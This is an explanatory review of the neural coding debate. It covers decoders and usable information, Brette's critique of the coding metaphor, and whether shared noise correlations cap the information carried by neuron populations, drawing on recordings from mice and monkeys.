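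Some of these arguments apply mainly to fMRI, where each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. Recording individual neurons avoids this problem, and in an artificial network researchers can measure every neuron exactly. The argument that classifiers are greedy applies in all three cases, because even with better measurements, a classifier can use a combination of signals that the system itself ignores.

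Ritchie and colleagues propose to amend the dictum by using a psychological model to connect the structure of neural activity to behaviour. Psychologists have long represented stimuli as points in a space built from people's similarity judgements, and used distances in that space to predict choices and reaction times. If patterns of brain activity have the same structure, the same models should work on them. In two studies, people categorised objects faster when the activity lay further from a classifier's decision boundary, as such a model predicts.

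This is better evidence than accuracy alone because people's behaviour, unlike a classifier's accuracy, depends on how their brains decode the activity. But a region that doesn't drive behaviour would pass the same test if its activity shared the structure of activity in the region that does. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say the results so far are not enough to establish what the activity represents.

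### What a successful decoder shows

How much a successful decoder shows depends on how the experimenter tested it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that distinguishes brain responses to one photograph of a cat and one photograph of a dog. If it succeeds on new responses to the same two photographs, there is mutual information between the photographs and the activity. But a decoder would also pass this test with responses from the retina, where any two different images produce different responses.

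To show that a region separates cats from dogs, the experimenter has to test the decoder on animals it was not trained on. A decoder with many weights can fit the peculiarities of each training photograph, so testing it on the same photographs is not enough, even with a larger set. Success with new animals would still not show whether the region responds to the shape of the ears, the eyes or something else. The experimenter could investigate this with artificial images that contain only some of these features.

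A decoder's weights don't show where the information is. A voxel with no information of its own can receive a large weight because it helps cancel noise, as the untuned neuron did in the earlier two-neuron example. Reconstructions of what someone saw can also be misleading. If the decoder can only output realistic images, some of the detail in a reconstruction may come from that restriction and not from the brain.

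Kriegeskorte and Douglas also warn against treating a decoder as a model of how the brain works. Most decoders in sensory research infer the stimulus from brain activity, whereas the brain processes the stimulus to produce behaviour. A decoder that predicts a person's responses, including errors and reaction times, is a more plausible model of the brain.

Some evidence also suggests that real downstream neurons are not linear. Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, recorded from two connected brain areas, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, in four sleeping rats. They looked for groups of neurons that fired together in one area and "reader" neurons in the other that tended to fire 10 to 30 milliseconds later. They found 347 pairs of a prefrontal group and an amygdala reader, and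 502 in the opposite direction.

The readers responded more strongly to a group than the sum of their responses to its individual members. They also responded more when two members fired once each, less than 25 milliseconds apart, than when one member fired twice. Many could distinguish their own group from another that shared at least a quarter of its members. Pompili and colleagues did not stimulate the groups directly, so the evidence that the groups drive the readers is indirect. If they do, a linear decoder is an unreliable substitute for a real reader, because it can miss information that a real reader extracts and find information that no real reader could.

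### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) includes the decoder in its measure of information. The decoder comes from a family of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor f assigns a probability to every possible value of a variable Y, either after observing another variable X or without observing anything. If the value that occurs is y, the predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to y. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9.

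The usable information from X to Y is the drop in average loss that observing X makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that predictors in the family can achieve or approach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. The family must allow a predictor to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if X and Y are independent, so the second view still requires statistical dependence.

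If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals the amount of variance in Y that linear regression explains. Familiar decoding scores can therefore be special cases of usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can depend on which variable is predicted from the other, because some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

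Encryption shows the difference between mutual information and usable information. Suppose someone intercepts a message encrypted with RSA, a common public-key method, and knows the public key. The encrypted text determines the original, so both have the same mutual information with anything the interceptor wants to know. But a program that analyses ordinary language would learn almost nothing from the encrypted text and much more from the original. Decrypting the message therefore increases the usable information for that program, but it cannot increase the mutual information. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality, which states that no computation on X alone can increase its mutual information with Y.

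Suppose a one-bit message m is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a fair coin toss sets the key k to 0 or 1. The encrypted bit c is 0 if m and k are the same and 1 if they differ. The reader is a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the sum into a probability.

To recover the message from c and k, the reader has to detect whether they differ, which a weighted sum cannot do. When k is 0, a c of 1 means that the message is 1, but when k is 1, it means that the message is 0. Any weight on c that helps in one case hurts equally in the other, so the reader can do no better than give each message a probability of 0.5. Adding an earlier neuron, b, that is 1 only when c and k are both 1 lets the reader recover the message, because the message equals the weighted sum c + k − 2b.

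| Inputs to the reader | Mutual information with the message | Usable information for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| c and k | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| c, k and b | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The decrypted message | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first two rows show that mutual information already accounts for the difference a secret key makes. Only the difference between the second and third rows requires a reader. De-Wit and colleagues also use a secret key as an example, but they conclude that there is no such thing as objective information. In larger networks too, a layer that encodes a variable in a highly non-linear form may have high mutual information with it but little usable information about it, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out.

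### Who chooses the decoder?

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative", which raises the worry that it reflects the theorist's choice of decoders and not the network. One reply is that a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary. How much salt dissolves depends on the liquid, but a chemist who chooses water still has to measure the amount. Similarly, once the theorist fixes the family of decoders, the amount of usable information depends only on the network and its inputs.

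This reply is correct, but the amount of information then depends on the family of decoders, and small differences between families can matter. The earlier neuron's activity is one feature minus another. Linear regression on that activity misses half of each feature's variance, but a single artificial neuron with an S-shaped curve can extract all of the mutual information, and many researchers would call that a linear decoder too. Without a reason to prefer one family, the second view doesn't determine how much information the neuron carries.

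The network's own structure may justify the choice of decoder. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a decoder should have the same structure as the part of the network that receives the activity. They tested this on the attention heads of BERT, an early language model. These heads determine how much the processing of each word draws on each of the others. The decoder had the same form as an attention head, but they trained its weights from scratch to predict each sentence's syntax tree, which shows the grammatical dependencies between words.

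Pimentel and colleagues estimated that English sentences contain an average of 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees. Their decoder could extract up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and 27.7 and 25.5 bits from two related models. A more restricted decoder, similar to those in earlier research, extracted at most 23 bits, so it underestimated what an attention head could use. They hold that BERT's activity contains as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so an unrestricted decoder would not have helped.

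This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, because the theorist no longer chooses the decoder's form. But it shows only what an attention head could extract with suitable weights. When Pimentel and colleagues examined the weights that BERT's own heads had learned, none produced anything close to a syntax tree. Each head might use part of the information, but the 28.0 bits are only an upper limit on what any one head uses. Showing that the network uses the information requires a different kind of experiment.

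How much of the network counts as the decoder is also unclear. In the encryption example, a single neuron that receives c and k can extract nothing about the message, but two layers of neurons can extract all of it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly note that in the brain, the processing between two regions is part of the decoder for the first and part of the encoder for the second. If the question is what the system can use, the natural decoder is all the processing that comes later. For an early layer of a deep network, the later layers may be able to extract nearly all the mutual information, so the second view would hardly differ from the first. The two views differ most near the output, where little processing remains.

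In a brain, the reader can also change. Pompili and colleagues found that after rats learned to fear a stimulus, many of the same groups of amygdala neurons were still active during sleep, but some had gained prefrontal readers and others had lost them. If only actual readers count, the information a group carries can change while its activity stays the same. This is less troubling than a case where killing some bees changes what a predator's state represents, because the change in readers happens inside the animal and may affect its behavior.

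Fixing the reader still doesn't determine which variable the activity is about. A linear reader of the earlier rotated pair of neurons could extract the two features or their sum and difference equally well. Specifying the reader rules out variables it cannot extract but gives no reason to choose among the rest.

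## Third view: the information belongs to the experimenter's description

If neither statistical dependence nor a reader determines which variable some activity is about, perhaps only the experimenter does. On this third view, "this neuron encodes sound location" describes an experiment, and treating the code as something the brain has is a mistake.

The best-known case for this view is *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018). The neuroscientist Romain Brette accepts that neural activity correlates with things in the world, but he argues that "coding" is a metaphor taken from communication and that it misleads neuroscientists about what the correlations show. The journal published 27 commentaries on the article, many of them critical.

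### Details missing from the response

Brette's first argument is that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's response does not carry. Suppose an experimenter plays sounds from four locations, ranging from straight ahead (0 degrees) to 60 degrees to the right. An imaginary neuron without noise fires at these rates, in spikes per second:

| Loudness | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° |
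|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 decibels | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 60 decibels | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 70 decibels | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 80 decibels | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

If every sound is at 60 decibels and the four locations are equally likely, the rate always identifies the location, so the neuron carries 2 bits about it. The experimenter's report that 40 spikes per second means 40 degrees would be true only for sounds at 60 decibels. At 50 decibels the same rate goes with 60 degrees, and at 80 decibels with a sound straight ahead. Nothing in the firing rate indicates how loud the sound was.

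Outside the laboratory, loudness varies. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the neuron carries only 0.66 bits about location. A rate of 10 or 70 still identifies one location, but a rate of 40 leaves all four equally likely.

A defender of the permissive view can accept both figures, since each is correct for its own set of sounds. But this concedes much of Brette's point, because the experimenter, by holding loudness fixed, made the neuron look three times as informative as it is when loudness varies.

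A better reply is to add another neuron. Suppose its rate also rises by 10 with each step in loudness, but falls by 10 with each step to the right. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the effect of loudness, so the pair carries the full 2 bits. For loudness, then, a population clearly differs in kind from a single neuron, though Brette, replying to a similar suggestion, says it does not for the problem he has in mind. His stronger objection is to ask what a neuron that encodes location should do when there are two sounds, or only the sound of the wind. A larger population might handle these cases too, but an experiment that plays one sound at a time cannot show whether it does.

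Adaptation raises a similar problem. Many sensory neurons fire less and less while a stimulus stays the same, and some researchers argue that this increases the information they transmit. Brette objects that only someone who knows how the code has changed can use the extra information. The experimenter knows, but later parts of the brain have no separate access to the stimulus. Researchers would need to show that those parts compensate for the change before concluding that the animal benefits.

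Brette also gives a real example from hearing. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by the difference in loudness between the two ears, and experimenters found neurons in the brainstem whose firing rates followed that difference. For decades, the standard view was that these neurons encode the difference, although a few authors noted that the neurons also respond to timing, overall loudness and the mix of frequencies. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells and missing the ones that send signals to other areas. Brette blames the coding metaphor for making the standard view so convincing. But better recordings exposed the error, so the case counts more against careless use of the metaphor than against the metaphor itself.

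### Who knows the code?

Brette's second argument is that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning someone already knows. Morse code, for example, works because the people at both ends know what the signals stand for. The experimenter knows what the stimulus was because they chose it, but the brain has to learn about the world from the relations between its sensory signals and its actions. If one part of the brain decodes activity from another, it must already know how that activity relates to the world, which is what the code was supposed to explain.

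Activity can correlate with something without being a code for it. Heart cells, for example, fire faster when a person runs, so their rate correlates with running speed, but the commentators Schultz and Gava deny that it reasonably counts as a code for speed. Brette replies that their definition of a neural code, as the rules that map sensory events onto neural activity, does not explain why the heart cells' rate fails to count.

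The second view's explanation is that nothing in the body seems to work out running speed from the heartbeat. Brette rejects this kind of answer because decoding, taken literally, means turning a signal back into the original message. The brain produces more activity, and eventually movement, rather than turning its activity back into angles and decibels.

He is right about the word, but the second view doesn't need it. Information is usable as long as a later stage could respond differently depending on the variable, and a neuron can do that without knowing anything. An endless series of readers is therefore a problem only for theories in which the reader has to understand the signal.

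That threat may also apply to Brette's own position. In *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agrees that it is a mistake to picture sensory activity as messages sent to a receiver. But he asks Brette to name an ability that scientists cannot explain if they call this activity a code. He adds that Brette's preferred term, "representation", raises the same question of what is represented and to whom.

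In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentators, Brette (2019) defends a weaker notion of representation. A cat can turn its eyes towards the source of a click that lasted a tenth of a millisecond, so its behaviour depends on the sound's location after the sound has ended. According to Brette, this justifies saying that the cat behaves as if it represented the location, but not that the firing of certain neurons stands for it. He prefers to treat representation as a process, such as anticipating the results of an action, but admits that this raises more questions than it answers.

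### A chain or a loop?

Brette's third argument is that talk of coding misdescribes causation in the brain. Neurons constantly affect one another, and the animal's movements change what it senses next, rather than everything following a chain in which a stimulus produces a code, the brain decodes it and behaviour follows. Neurons also respond to individual spikes, not to firing rates, which are averages that the experimenter calculates.

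Brette compares the coding picture to a bureaucracy. One official fills in a form, for instance about the orientation of an edge, and another later reads it and fills in the next form. Reading a form doesn't change it, and there is no set time for reading it. Brette argues that such a system could hardly interact with its surroundings in real time. This argument is the closest he comes to answering Harnad's challenge.

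Brette proposes describing the whole loop instead. In the stretch reflex, when a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Brette says one can explain why the muscle settles at a stable length by analysing the neurons and the muscle as a single system, without looking for a code for stretch.

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend coding as one form of analysis by decomposition. In this kind of analysis, researchers explain a psychological ability by dividing it into simpler functions, and keep dividing until the simplest functions involve no psychology. Brette had argued that only the whole organism has a function. Barack and Jaegle reply that biologists routinely assign functions to parts, and say, for example, that the heart's function is to circulate blood. They also argue that one-way relations between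 pairs of parts can still form a loop, and that a series of discrete steps can closely approximate a continuous, circular system.

Brette answers with two examples in which the behavior of one part, with everything else fixed, is a poor guide to how the whole system works. Two meshed gears can turn freely, but if three gears each mesh with the other two, none can turn. In a car park with ten spaces for twelve employees, any one employee who arrives earlier will find a space, but if everyone arrives earlier, two will still have nowhere to park.

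The gear example partly supports Barack and Jaegle, however. The gears lock because touching gears must turn in opposite directions, and the third gear cannot turn opposite to both of the others. This explanation is a decomposition, because it starts with pairs of parts and adds how they fit together. Brette's stronger reply is that coding research usually relates a neuron to something in the outside world rather than to the neurons around it, so it can entirely leave out how the parts fit together.

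Brette still accepts that coding may suit the conversion of light into electrical signals, and perhaps the optic nerve, where a lot of activity has to pass through a narrow channel. He thinks questions about noise and redundancy make sense there. Reeke (2019), in *Not just a bad metaphor*, takes the criticism further and denies that the brain contains any algorithms.

### Better and worse choices

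In *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, Rathkopf argues that information estimates can depend on an investigator's choices even though some choices are better than others. He imagines a nocturnal animal whose surroundings are bright half the time, dusky a quarter of the time, and dark a quarter of the time. A sensory neuron has a different state for each condition, so it carries 1.5 bits about the light. But the motor neuron that receives its signals cannot distinguish the dusk state from the dark state, so the figure is 1 bit if we count only the differences that the motor neuron can detect.

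Rathkopf thinks 1 bit is the figure biologists need. He does not deny the correlation behind the other half bit, but calls it idle because the animal cannot exploit it. The correlation between the direction of the wind and the position of a person's hair is also idle. A similar correlation in crickets is not idle, because their nervous systems use hairs that move with the air to detect predators.

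So far, this is a version of the second view. Rathkopf's account of how experimenters measure information bears more directly on the third. Experimenters record how much a neuron's activity varies across many stimuli, then subtract the noise, which they measure by repeating one stimulus. This assumes that the neuron's function is to carry information about stimuli of that kind. If it has some other function, they may be subtracting part of the signal.

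Evidence can show whether the assumption is correct. The usual estimate for H1, the blowfly's motion-sensitive neuron, is 81 bits per second. Lesion experiments show that H1 tracks horizontal motion, and it connects closely to the cells that control horizontal turns. Each side of the brain has only one H1 neuron, so when a fly turns accurately, researchers can be fairly sure that it is using H1. A moving pattern of vertical stripes is therefore an objectively better stimulus than a series of photographs of faces.

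Rathkopf holds that the amount of information depends on a physical receiver, not on anyone's beliefs. Gallistel and his co-author King conclude that communicated information is subjective. For example, if a politician picks one of four prepared speeches at random, the speechwriter learns only 2 bits, while an audience that has heard none of them learns far more. Rathkopf replies that a receiving neuron, unlike a person, has no beliefs, only sensitivities that scientists can often measure.

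This is convincing for H1, but researchers study H1 partly because its function is unusually clear. Rathkopf accepts that if a neuron has several functions that are hard to separate, no single estimate may be final. Many neurons in the cortex are probably like this.

Researchers sometimes infer a neuron's function by finding the stimuli about which it carries the most information. Rathkopf defends the practice on evolutionary grounds, but notes a rival proposal that evolution maximises information per unit of energy, which could favour different stimuli. The practice also risks circularity, because the amount of information helps determine what the information is about.

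The philosopher Nir Fresco concedes more to the third view. In *Information, Cognition, and Objectivity* (2021), he argues that informational descriptions can explain how brains work even if information depends on minds. Similarly, a substance is poisonous only relative to the organisms it harms, but a doctor can still explain a death by saying that the person swallowed poison.

Fresco thinks that either of two kinds of objectivity would be enough. One, from the philosopher Karl Popper, rests on agreement between investigators. The other, response-dependence, makes what counts as information depend on how normal receivers respond. Agreement alone seems too weak, since researchers who study hearing agreed for decades about neurons that turned out to be the wrong ones. Popper's kind is more plausible if the agreement has to survive testing, because tests eventually exposed that error. Response-dependence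 is closer to Rathkopf's position and has the same difficulty when nobody knows what the normal receiver is.

### When researchers can inspect everything

Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, applied Brette's argument to artificial networks. They argued that thinking about neural codes had contributed little to recent progress in AI. The researchers who built AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, specified its goal and how it would plan and learn, but did not have to design its internal codes. Santoro and colleagues also argued that an agent's actions determine what it observes next, so it has no fixed set of stimuli to encode. Brette cites both points with approval.

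But the commentary is mainly about how to build intelligent systems. Santoro and colleagues accept that researchers can usefully analyse a network's representations after training, whether or not these meet Brette's criteria for a code. They cite grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Similar activity has emerged in artificial networks trained to navigate, which helps explain why such a code might arise.

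Brette's causal argument mostly fails for a network that processes each input in a single pass. Each layer computes its activity from earlier layers, and later layers do not change it. Such a network fits fairly well the description of a bureaucracy, which Brette considers a poor model of the brain. The activities are also the numbers that the next layer receives, not averages calculated by an experimenter. Loops appear when a language model reads the text it has just produced, or when an agent acts on its surroundings. Even then, researchers can record every step inside the network, although not necessarily everything in its surroundings.

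Full access also removes some practical problems. Researchers who record every neuron cannot miss an important type of cell, and they can repeat an input exactly while changing one detail. They can also observe Rathkopf's receiver, here the later layers, and check directly whether it responds identically to two states. If it does, the network does not use the difference between those states. Only causal tests can show which of the remaining differences the network uses.

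The argument about experimental details also applies to artificial networks, though less strongly. If the neuron in the table belonged to one, researchers could determine exactly how its activity depends on location and loudness. They would still need to know how often each combination occurs to say whether the neuron carries 2 bits about location or 0.66. They could take those frequencies from the training data, which is less arbitrary than using a laboratory's choice of stimuli, but the network may later receive very different inputs.

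Brette's argument about meaning applies almost unchanged to artificial networks. A researcher adds the label "French" after seeing which inputs produce the activity; the weights themselves are unlabeled. Rathkopf points out that in computing, engineers' conventions determine what counts as a symbol. Those conventions cover the numbers in a network's memory, but no engineer decided which direction would stand for which feature. Training is a rough substitute for the evolutionary history that gives a neuron its function. Researchers can tell from it what the whole network learned to do, such as predicting the next word, but they still have to work out what each direction contributes.

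## Does shared noise limit what a population can carry?

On any of the three views, noise reduces the information that neural activity carries. Neuroscientists have argued for three decades about whether shared noise limits that information no matter how many neurons there are, and even the largest recordings have not fully settled the question.

### A monkey no better than one neuron

In 1992, Britten, Shadlen, Newsome and Movshon described an experiment in which monkeys watched a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, which the monkeys had to report, and the rest moved at random. Reducing the share that moved together made the task harder. While a monkey worked, the experimenters recorded from one neuron at a time in the motion-sensitive middle temporal area (MT), then compared how reliably the neuron's firing and the monkey's choices distinguished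 the two directions. On average, the neurons did about as well as the monkeys. Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, credit this work with starting the debate over shared noise.

The result was puzzling because a monkey has many MT neurons. If their noise were independent, 100 similar neurons would have 100 times the J of one neuron and give an estimate ten times as precise, so the monkey should easily have outperformed any single neuron. In 1994, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome suggested that shared noise was the reason it did not. They recorded from pairs of MT neurons at the same time and found an average noise correlation of 0.12.

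A correlation of 0.12 is weak, but its effect builds up as neurons are pooled. Suppose N neurons all have a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and every pair has noise correlation c. The neurons are interchangeable, so the best estimate comes from adding up their responses. A one-degree change in the stimulus changes the sum by N. The variance of the sum is N from the neurons' own noise, plus N(N − 1)c from the noise they share. Dividing the squared change by the variance gives

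J = N² / [N + N(N − 1)c] = N / [1 + (N − 1)c].

With two neurons, this gives the 2/(1 + c) from the earlier example. As N grows, J approaches 1/c. When c is 0.12, that limit is 8.3, so a million neurons are equivalent to only about eight independent ones. The first 100 neurons bring J to 7.8, and the next 900 add only 0.5. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke compare the effect to shrinking the population.

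An ideal observer of the whole pool would still be 2.9 times as precise as one neuron. Shared noise therefore explains most of the gap between the monkeys' expected and actual performance, but the rest must have another cause. The monkeys may, for instance, also have relied on neurons poorly suited to the task.

### Neurons with different slopes

The ceiling of 1/c depends on all the neurons having the same slope. Suppose instead that their slopes vary, with mean m and variance v, while every pair still has noise correlation c. The formula for J then becomes

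J = m²N / [1 + (N − 1)c] + vN / (1 − c).

The left-hand term levels off as before, but the right-hand term grows in proportion to N. In this model, the shared noise raises or lowers every neuron's response by the same amount, so if a change of stimulus moves some responses more than others, a decoder can compare them and cancel the noise, much as it could for the pair with opposite slopes. With c at 0.12, 1,000 neurons have a J of 292 instead of 8.3 if half of them have a slope of 0.5 and half have a slope of 1.5.

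Real neurons vary in this way, even when they prefer the same stimulus. Theorists therefore proposed that diversity could help a population avoid the pooling limit, as Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues (2013) recount in *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding*.

The right-hand term also increases with c, so stronger correlations can help. Raising c from 0.12 to 0.3 increases J for the 1,000 mixed neurons from 292 to about 360. *The effect of noise correlations in populations of diversely tuned neurons* (Ecker, Berens and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar benefit in more realistic models, in which neurons with similar tuning share more noise. In those models, stronger correlations could substantially improve accuracy in populations of more than a few hundred neurons.

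Ecker and colleagues trace the improvement to noise entropy, a measure of how variable the joint responses are. If each neuron's own variability stays the same, stronger correlations rule out some combinations of responses and so reduce the overall noise. When they held noise entropy constant, the accuracy of very large populations did not depend on the correlations.

### Noise that looks like the stimulus

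Varied slopes help only if the noise affects neurons differently from the way the stimulus does. Moreno-Bote and colleagues, in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the noise that remains harmful. Suppose noise in the eye sometimes makes an edge at 45 degrees drive V1 neurons exactly as an edge at 45.1 degrees would. Each neuron's response then shifts by 0.1 times its slope. A real 0.1-degree rotation of the edge would cause the same shifts, so no decoder of these neurons could distinguish it from the noise.

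If the jitter has variance e, it adds e times the product of two neurons' slopes to their shared variation. In matrix form, the noise covariance becomes

Σ = Σ₀ + e f′f′ᵀ,

where Σ₀ is the covariance without the jitter. These are the differential correlations introduced earlier. Let J₀ be the information the neurons would carry without them. The best linear estimate then has variance 1/J₀, and the jitter adds e to that variance:

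1/J = 1/J₀ + e, so J = J₀ / (1 + eJ₀).

If e is 0.01, a jitter of about 0.1 degrees, then J is 50 when J₀ is 100 and only 91 when J₀ is 1,000. J cannot exceed 1/e, or 100, however large J₀ becomes. The MT calculation is the special case in which all the slopes are 1. Noise that moves every neuron by the same amount then looks just like a change of stimulus, and e equals c.

The table compares the cases. Half of the mixed slopes are 0.5 and half are 1.5, and the last column adds differential correlations to the column before it.

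| Neurons | J, equal slopes, independent noise | J, equal slopes, c = 0.12 | J, mixed slopes, c = 0.12 | J, mixed slopes, c = 0.12, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.8 | 36 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.3 | 292 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.3 | 2,849 | 97 |

Differential correlations can be far too small to detect in pairs of neurons. Suppose each neuron has a noise variance of 1 and a slope of 0.1. If e is 0.01, the jitter adds only 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, to the correlation between any two neurons. An experimenter would need roughly 100 million trials to measure a single pair that precisely. Yet the same jitter would halve the information in 10,000 such neurons with otherwise independent noise. Larger correlations of other kinds may not reduce the information, so the average correlation in a recording is a poor guide to whether information is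 capped.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues also proposed that only differential correlations can cap information, but they proved this only for certain kinds of noise. Moosavi and colleagues proved it for experiments that draw larger and larger samples from a fixed population. If J keeps rising towards a finite limit as the sample grows, the noise must contain differential correlations. The result may not hold if the population changes, for instance because new neurons grow.

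### Recordings of hundreds and thousands of neurons

Differential correlations are hard to measure directly, so researchers usually look for their effect on how information grows with the number of neurons. Rumyantsev and colleagues built a microscope with 16 laser beams to record neurons across a mouse's entire V1. The microscope detects fluorescence that increases when calcium enters a firing neuron. The team recorded 1,031 to 2,191 cells at once in each of five awake mice while the mice watched moving gratings tilted 30 degrees to either side of vertical.

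After excluding trials in which the mouse was running, they had only 217 to 332 trials per stimulus, far fewer than the number of cells. To avoid fitting noise, they reduced the activity to the five dimensions that best separated the two gratings. They calculated d′, the distance between the average responses to the two stimuli divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the direction that best separates them. For two similar stimuli, d′² is J multiplied by the squared difference between them.

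When Rumyantsev and colleagues shuffled the trials to remove noise correlations, d′² grew in proportion to the number of cells. In the unshuffled data it grew more and more slowly, and they report that it reached a plateau at about 1,000 cells. The results fitted the formula for differential correlations, with J₀ proportional to the number of cells. However, "plateau" overstates how far the fitted curve has levelled off, since on average it reaches only about two thirds of its ceiling at 1,000 cells and 95 per cent at about 10,000.

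The recordings also showed why the total amount of noise is a poor guide to how much it limits discrimination. The strongest pattern of shared noise was about ten times as large as any other, but it had almost no effect on d′ because it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the two gratings. The main pattern that did line up with that direction was much weaker, only the third largest. About 90 per cent of the shared fluctuations therefore did little to limit discrimination.

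In 2020, Bartolo and colleagues reported signs of a limit in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning actions. They implanted eight electrode arrays in two macaques and recorded more than 500 neurons at once while the monkeys looked to the left or right. The average noise correlation was only about 0.001, but information about the eye movement grew much more slowly than the number of neurons. Shuffling the trials made the growth linear.

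Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, estimated a ceiling from smaller samples. They recorded 273 to 386 V1 neurons at a time in four mice over 16 sessions, while faint gratings drifted in one of eight directions. About a third of the neurons had no clear tuning, but they stayed in the analysis because such neurons can help a decoder cancel noise. The model assumes that, without differential correlations, each neuron would add the same amount of information, a, on average:

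1/J = 1/(aN) + 1/J_max.

If this is right, a plot of 1/J against 1/N is a straight line. Extending the line to 1/N = 0, where the number of neurons is infinite, gives 1/J_max. The plots were almost perfectly straight in every session, and 1/J_max was always above zero, which implies that J has a cap. J reaches 95 per cent of J_max when N = 19 J_max/a. In these mice, that was tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in V1.

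A cap like this means that much of V1's information is redundant, but not that only a few neurons carry it. Kafashan and colleagues found that no small group of neurons was best for all directions. The best neurons for distinguishing one pair of directions, about 30 per cent of the population, held 90 per cent of the recorded information about that pair, but only about 55 per cent of the information about a neighbouring pair.

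In 2021, Stringer and colleagues published much larger recordings. In one experiment, they recorded about 20,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice while showing gratings at random orientations between 43 and 47 degrees, with about 1,000 trials per degree. A linear decoder using these neurons' activity could tell whether a grating was above or below 45 degrees with 75 per cent accuracy when it was about a third of a degree away. This is far less than the difference mice can detect in behavioural tests. The decoder kept improving as they added neurons, with no sign of levelling off.

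### Growth without a cap

Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed these recordings, which contain 17,631 to 21,469 neurons per mouse, and concluded that information would grow without limit as neurons were added. They treated gratings up to 45 degrees as one stimulus and those above 45 degrees as another, then drew random groups of neurons of different sizes. For each group, they split J into contributions from independent directions of noise, as in the earlier two-neuron example. To calculate each contribution, they multiplied the squared length of f′ by the fraction of that squared length lying along the direction (the direction's share of the signal), then divided by the noise variance along the same direction.

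The squared length of f′ grows in proportion to N, because each new neuron adds its own squared slope. The total noise variance also grows in proportion to N, so the variance along any one direction can't keep growing faster than that. A direction that holds a fixed share of the signal contributes a fixed amount to J if its noise variance grows as fast as N, and a growing amount if the variance grows more slowly. J can therefore level off only if, as N grows, nearly all of the signal ends up along directions where the noise variance grows as fast as N.

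Two exponents determine whether this happens. The exponent α describes how the noise variance declines from the noisiest direction to quieter ones. Among the noisiest directions, the variance of the i-th is proportional to

N / i^(1+α).

α averaged 0.18 across the five mice. It was 0.164 in the mouse that Moosavi and colleagues use as their main example, so the tenth-noisiest direction in that mouse was about a fifteenth as noisy as the noisiest.

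The exponent γ describes how the signal lines up with the noise. The share of the signal along a direction is proportional to the noise variance in that direction raised to the power γ. If γ were zero, the signal would be spread evenly across all directions. In the example mouse, γ was 1.415, so a direction with ten times the noise variance of another has 26 times the share of the signal. The signal is therefore concentrated in the noisiest directions, which reduces precision.

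To see whether it is concentrated enough to create a cap, we can add up the contributions to J. Dividing a direction's share of the signal by its noise variance leaves the variance raised to the power γ − 1. In a large population, the i-th direction therefore contributes an amount proportional to 1/i^s, where

s = (1 + α)(γ − 1).

More neurons mean more directions, so J grows like the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, with about N terms. That sum approaches a finite limit only if s is greater than 1. In the example mouse, s is 1.164 × 0.415, or 0.48, so the sum keeps growing, roughly as N^(1−s), or N^0.52. J would level off only if γ were above (2 + α)/(1 + α), which is 1.86 for this mouse. In all five mice, γ was below the critical value for that mouse.

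Growth as N^0.52 is still much slower than growth with independent noise. Ten times as many neurons would increase J by a factor of 3.3 instead of 10. On this account, shared noise makes the neurons redundant but doesn't set an upper limit on what the population can carry.

A finite number of trials can distort both exponents. After correcting for this, Moosavi and colleagues obtained averages of 0.10 for α and 1.26 for γ. The average for γ is still well below the corrected critical value of 1.91. By the same formula, these averages imply faster growth, at about N^0.7. The conclusion that there is no cap is therefore more certain than the exact rate of growth.

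### Why the conclusions differ

The disagreement is partly about methods. Rumyantsev and colleagues kept only five dimensions of the activity, whereas Moosavi and colleagues used all the noise directions. Each of the quieter directions contains little of the signal, but there are so many that together they keep J growing. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the earlier method to simulated neurons whose information had no limit, the information still appeared to level off.

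Rumyantsev and colleagues checked their result with other methods, including regularised regression, which penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise. They applied it to publicly available recordings from an early version of the study by Stringer and colleagues, and again found a plateau. But this method can also suppress the contribution of quiet directions, so it may not be an independent check.

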